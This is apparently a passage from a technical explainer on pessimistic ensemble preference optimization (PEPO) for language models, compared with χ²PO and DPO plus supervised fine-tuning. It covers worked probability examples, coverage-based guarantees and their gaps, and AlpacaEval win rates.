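| Plain average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |

A language model has too many possible responses to add up their lowest probabilities, but rejection sampling avoids the sum. It draws a response from member 1 and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it, divided by the probability member 1 gives it. In the example, it accepts y₁ a third of the time and the other two responses always, so it accepts 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 60% of draws. This acceptance rate equals the sum of the lowest probabilities, and an answer takes about 1.7 draws on average.

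### Which errors the minimum removes

Chance partly determines which responses outside the data gain probability during a DPO run. Suppose y₁ is the preferred response and no rater has seen y₂ or y₃. One ensemble member assigns the three responses probabilities of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and the other assigns (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). PEPO takes the lowest probability for each response, which is 0.1 for all three, and rescales these values to sum to 1. This raises the probability of the preferred response from 10% to 33%.

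If both members had ended up at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), PEPO would have changed nothing. In the four-word model, training on any subset in which "good clear text" beats "good clear mess" leads to "text text text", so all the members would make the same mistake. Real members also start from the same base model, and subsets of one dataset usually have the same length bias. PEPO should therefore help with errors that vary between subsets, but not with errors that come from the whole dataset or the base model.

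### Combining the members token by token

Small disagreements between policies add up over a long response, so rejection sampling accepts fewer draws as the policies diverge during training. Barla and colleagues report that the acceptance rate fell towards zero and that the sampler often reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer. Evaluating an 8B model on AlpacaEval 2 then took about 80 hours on one A100 GPU.

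The main experiments instead apply the rule to each token. At each position, the method takes the lowest probability any member assigns to each possible next token, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. The same evaluation took about 1.25 hours.

The token-level rule can give a different policy. Suppose a response starts with A or B, and that C or D follows A while nothing follows B:

| | AC | AD | B |
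|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Member 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| PEPO on whole responses | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| PEPO token by token | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The members assign the same probability to AC, but the token-level rule makes AC less likely because the members divide that probability differently between the two tokens. The rule also makes AD more likely, although the members' probabilities for AD differ by a factor of four.

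Barla and colleagues argue that the token-level rule is even more pessimistic and keeps the method's theoretical guarantee, but their proof doesn't cover this rule, which they used in their main experiments. They treat the rule in their proof as the optimal policy for a worst-case reward summed over tokens. That optimal policy would rescale the probabilities of whole responses, which gives 0.45, 0.18 and 0.36 in this example.

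They also tried replacing the minimum with the members' average probability minus η times their standard deviation. With two members, η = 1 gives exactly the minimum. With the η = 0.1 they used, the first example becomes roughly (0.40, 0.41, 0.20), almost the plain average. Rejection sampling with this variant accepted about 80% of draws and had a better win rate than the token-level rule. Some of PEPO's benefit may therefore come from averaging out the members' individual errors rather than from pessimism. A plain average would test this, but they do not report one.

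This variant took about 4 hours per evaluation. The paper describes it as eight times slower than the token-level method, but that figure seems to come from runs on different GPUs. On an A100, it was about three times slower.

### The coverage guarantee

A policy can learn which responses are good only from data that contain those responses. Theorists measure how poorly the data cover a policy's responses with a coverage coefficient C. They draw responses from the policy, divide the policy's probability of each response by the data source's probability of it, and average the ratios. If a policy always writes the same response, C is 10 when the source writes that response 10% of the time, and a million when the source writes it once in a million times.

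Known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy that training could produce, because one rare, overrated response can ruin the result. PEPO's guarantee depends only on C*, the coefficient of the policy π* with which one compares it:

J(π*) − J(π_PEPO) ≲ √(C* · e^R · |X| · |A|² / N)

Here J is the KL-penalized objective under the true reward, R is the highest possible reward, |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses, and N is the number of comparisons. The symbol ≲ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The bound holds with high probability, and it halves when the amount of data quadruples. PEPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose usual responses are common in the data, even if the data contain little else.

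The theorem holds only for finite tables of prompts and responses, where every entry has its own parameter. With about 10¹⁸⁸ possible responses of 40 tokens, the bound would be uninformative until N exceeded 10³⁷⁶. The theorem also requires about 3.5 · ln(|X| · |A|²/δ) members, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 40-token responses, that is more than 3,000, whereas the language-model experiments used two to four.

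Even for tables, the proof has a gap. It chooses λ so that a response with w wins in n comparisons gets a win probability of w/(n + 2). If one response wins three of four comparisons, it gets 3/6 and the other gets 1/6. No policy can satisfy both, because the two win probabilities a policy implies always add up to 1. The proof also assumes that repeats of each comparison are spread evenly over the subsets, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair.

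### χ²PO: a stronger penalty on rare responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, seek a similar guarantee with a single policy. Their method, χ²PO, appeared as χ-PO in the importance-weighting experiments. It modifies DPO by replacing log z in the implicit reward with z + log z, where z is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference policy's. It also clips the resulting reward difference to a fixed range.

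The change adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence to the KL penalty. Up to a constant, this penalty is the policy's average z over its own responses, which equals its coverage coefficient if the data came from the reference policy. Training therefore penalizes the policy for writing responses that the data cover poorly. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty alone allows the best policy to make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Adding the χ² penalty lowers this limit to about 9 times.

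Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with four responses. The data contain no comparison with y₁ or y₂, so they can't show which of the two is good, and both methods adopt the wrong reward function. With β = 0.1 and ten comparisons, the policies are:

| | y₀ | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Learned reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
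| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χ²PO | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

DPO nearly always outputs y₂, which is worthless. χ²PO learns the same mistake but still improves on the reference policy because it puts most of the probability on the well-covered y₀.

The extra term does little once responses have become less likely than under the reference policy. In the first worked example, the log-ratios were −1 and −11, so z is 0.37 for the preferred response and nearly zero for the rejected one. The margin of 10 becomes 10.37, and χ²PO trains almost like DPO. The loss does not measure where the lost probability went. To address this, the theorem assumes a limit on the implicit reward difference between any two responses, including those outside the data, but the clipping applies only to training pairs.

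With that assumption, the guarantee for χ²PO extends beyond finite tables to general classes of policies. It also requires that the responses come from the reference policy and that the class contains the optimal policy. The best bound grows with the square root of C*, but it requires choosing β based on C*, which is usually unknown. If β is chosen without knowing C*, the bound grows with C* itself. PEPO's bound doesn't need this tuning.

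### DPO plus supervised fine-tuning

The other rival is RPO, the loss that Liu and colleagues derived from their worst-case objective:

L = L_DPO + ηβ · average of −log π(y_base|x)

The second term is the imitation loss, averaged over responses from a baseline policy. The experiments used η = 0.005. The guarantee requires a condition that holds if the class of reward models is convex.

Huang and colleagues prove that the method can fail without convexity. In their four-response example, the two possible reward functions are mirror images. Both resulting policies therefore have the same imitation loss when the reference policy supplies the baseline responses, and the imitation term can't be used to distinguish the right policy from the wrong one. Averaging the two reward functions would give y₁ and y₂ a score of 0.5 each and remove the wrong policy's incentive to favor y₂, but the average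 isn't one of the candidate reward functions.

Liu and colleagues found modest gains on two 7B models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method's answers beat DPO's 56% and 54% of the time, on 150 prompts per model, with a standard error of about 4 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. They also found that preferred responses kept a higher log-probability and took this as evidence of less overoptimization, although this log-probability can also fall as answers improve.

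### When another model wrote the responses

According to Barla and colleagues, both competing methods require knowing the source of the responses, and PEPO does not. The objection is sound for χ²PO. They tested it with three possible answers. The data source produced the best answer 93% of the time, but the reference policy produced it only 0.025% of the time. A policy that always chooses this answer has a true coverage coefficient of 1.08, but χ²PO measures coverage against the reference policy, which gives 4,000. As a result, χ²PO avoided the best answer, while PEPO found it. When the reference policy had also generated the data, both χ²PO and PEPO beat DPO.

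The objection is weaker for DPO plus supervised fine-tuning, which needs baseline responses that the data cover. Liu and colleagues point out that the preferred responses in the dataset qualify. Imitating them requires only their text, not their probabilities under the models that wrote them.

### Win rates on AlpacaEval 2

Barla and colleagues compared the three methods on UltraFeedback, with the same judge as in their DPO runs. These are the win rates against each model's own starting point:

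| | PEPO (token-level) | χ²PO | DPO plus supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Each standard error is between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead over χ²PO is about 2.5 standard errors for each model. All runs used the same random seed, so these errors don't include variation between training runs. The rates are also not length-controlled, so longer answers could account for part of any lead.

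Each result comes from the method's best epoch. This allows a fair comparison of peak performance but leaves out any later decline, so we can't tell from the table whether χ²PO or supervised fine-tuning stopped overoptimization. PEPO may also have had more tuning, since Barla and colleagues tried several values of L and λ for it but list only one configuration for each of the other methods.

Their version of supervised fine-tuning differs from the one Liu and colleagues tested. It imitates both the preferred and the rejected responses to estimate the data source. Imitating rejected responses works against the DPO loss, so the original version might have done better.

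### Choosing the number of members

The evidence that PEPO limits overoptimization is that the token-level version's win rates, measured throughout training, rose and then levelled off, unlike DPO's. This version used three members for Llama and two for each of the two 7B models. More members made the 7B models worse because each member learned from less data. In a simulation with 20 possible answers, PEPO always found the best one, but it learned fastest with three members, whereas the theorem's formula gives 32 for a 5% chance of failure.

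PEPO may decline later than DPO partly because its members get fewer updates per epoch. With a batch size of 64, an epoch on about 60,000 pairs takes roughly 940 updates for DPO but only 310 for each of PEPO's three members. After six epochs, each member has had as many updates as DPO has after two. The two are not equivalent, because the member has seen each of its pairs six times, but plotting win rates by epoch still favors PEPO. Evaluating one member alone would show how much combining them helps, and plotting win rates against KL divergence would show whether PEPO gives better answers than DPO at the same distance from the reference policy.

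Without a reported control of this kind, two or three policies are a sensible starting point. Using so few also keeps each subset large enough to train a useful policy.

### What PEPO costs after training

An epoch of PEPO processes each comparison once, as DPO does. For the 8B model, an epoch took 3.6 hours on one GPU and 0.9 hours with four members on four GPUs, so the total GPU time was the same. The members share the frozen base model, so the extra adapters take little memory.

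All the members have to compute probabilities for every token, so generating an answer with three members takes about three times the computation of a single DPO model. For a widely used model, the extra computation could soon exceed what was used for training.

PEPO outputs a rule for combining adapters rather than one set of weights, so a later training stage would have no single checkpoint to start from. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend using it only as the last step of training. One could train an ordinary policy on answers sampled from the ensemble, but Barla and colleagues leave finding a single-policy version to future work.

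Unlike a single checkpoint, rejection sampling could let the system answer "I do not know" when the members disagree so much that the sampler accepts nothing within a set number of attempts. Barla and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. The limit would have to depend on the length of the answer, because disagreements accumulate over tokens and the sampler would otherwise reject long answers even when the members broadly agree.
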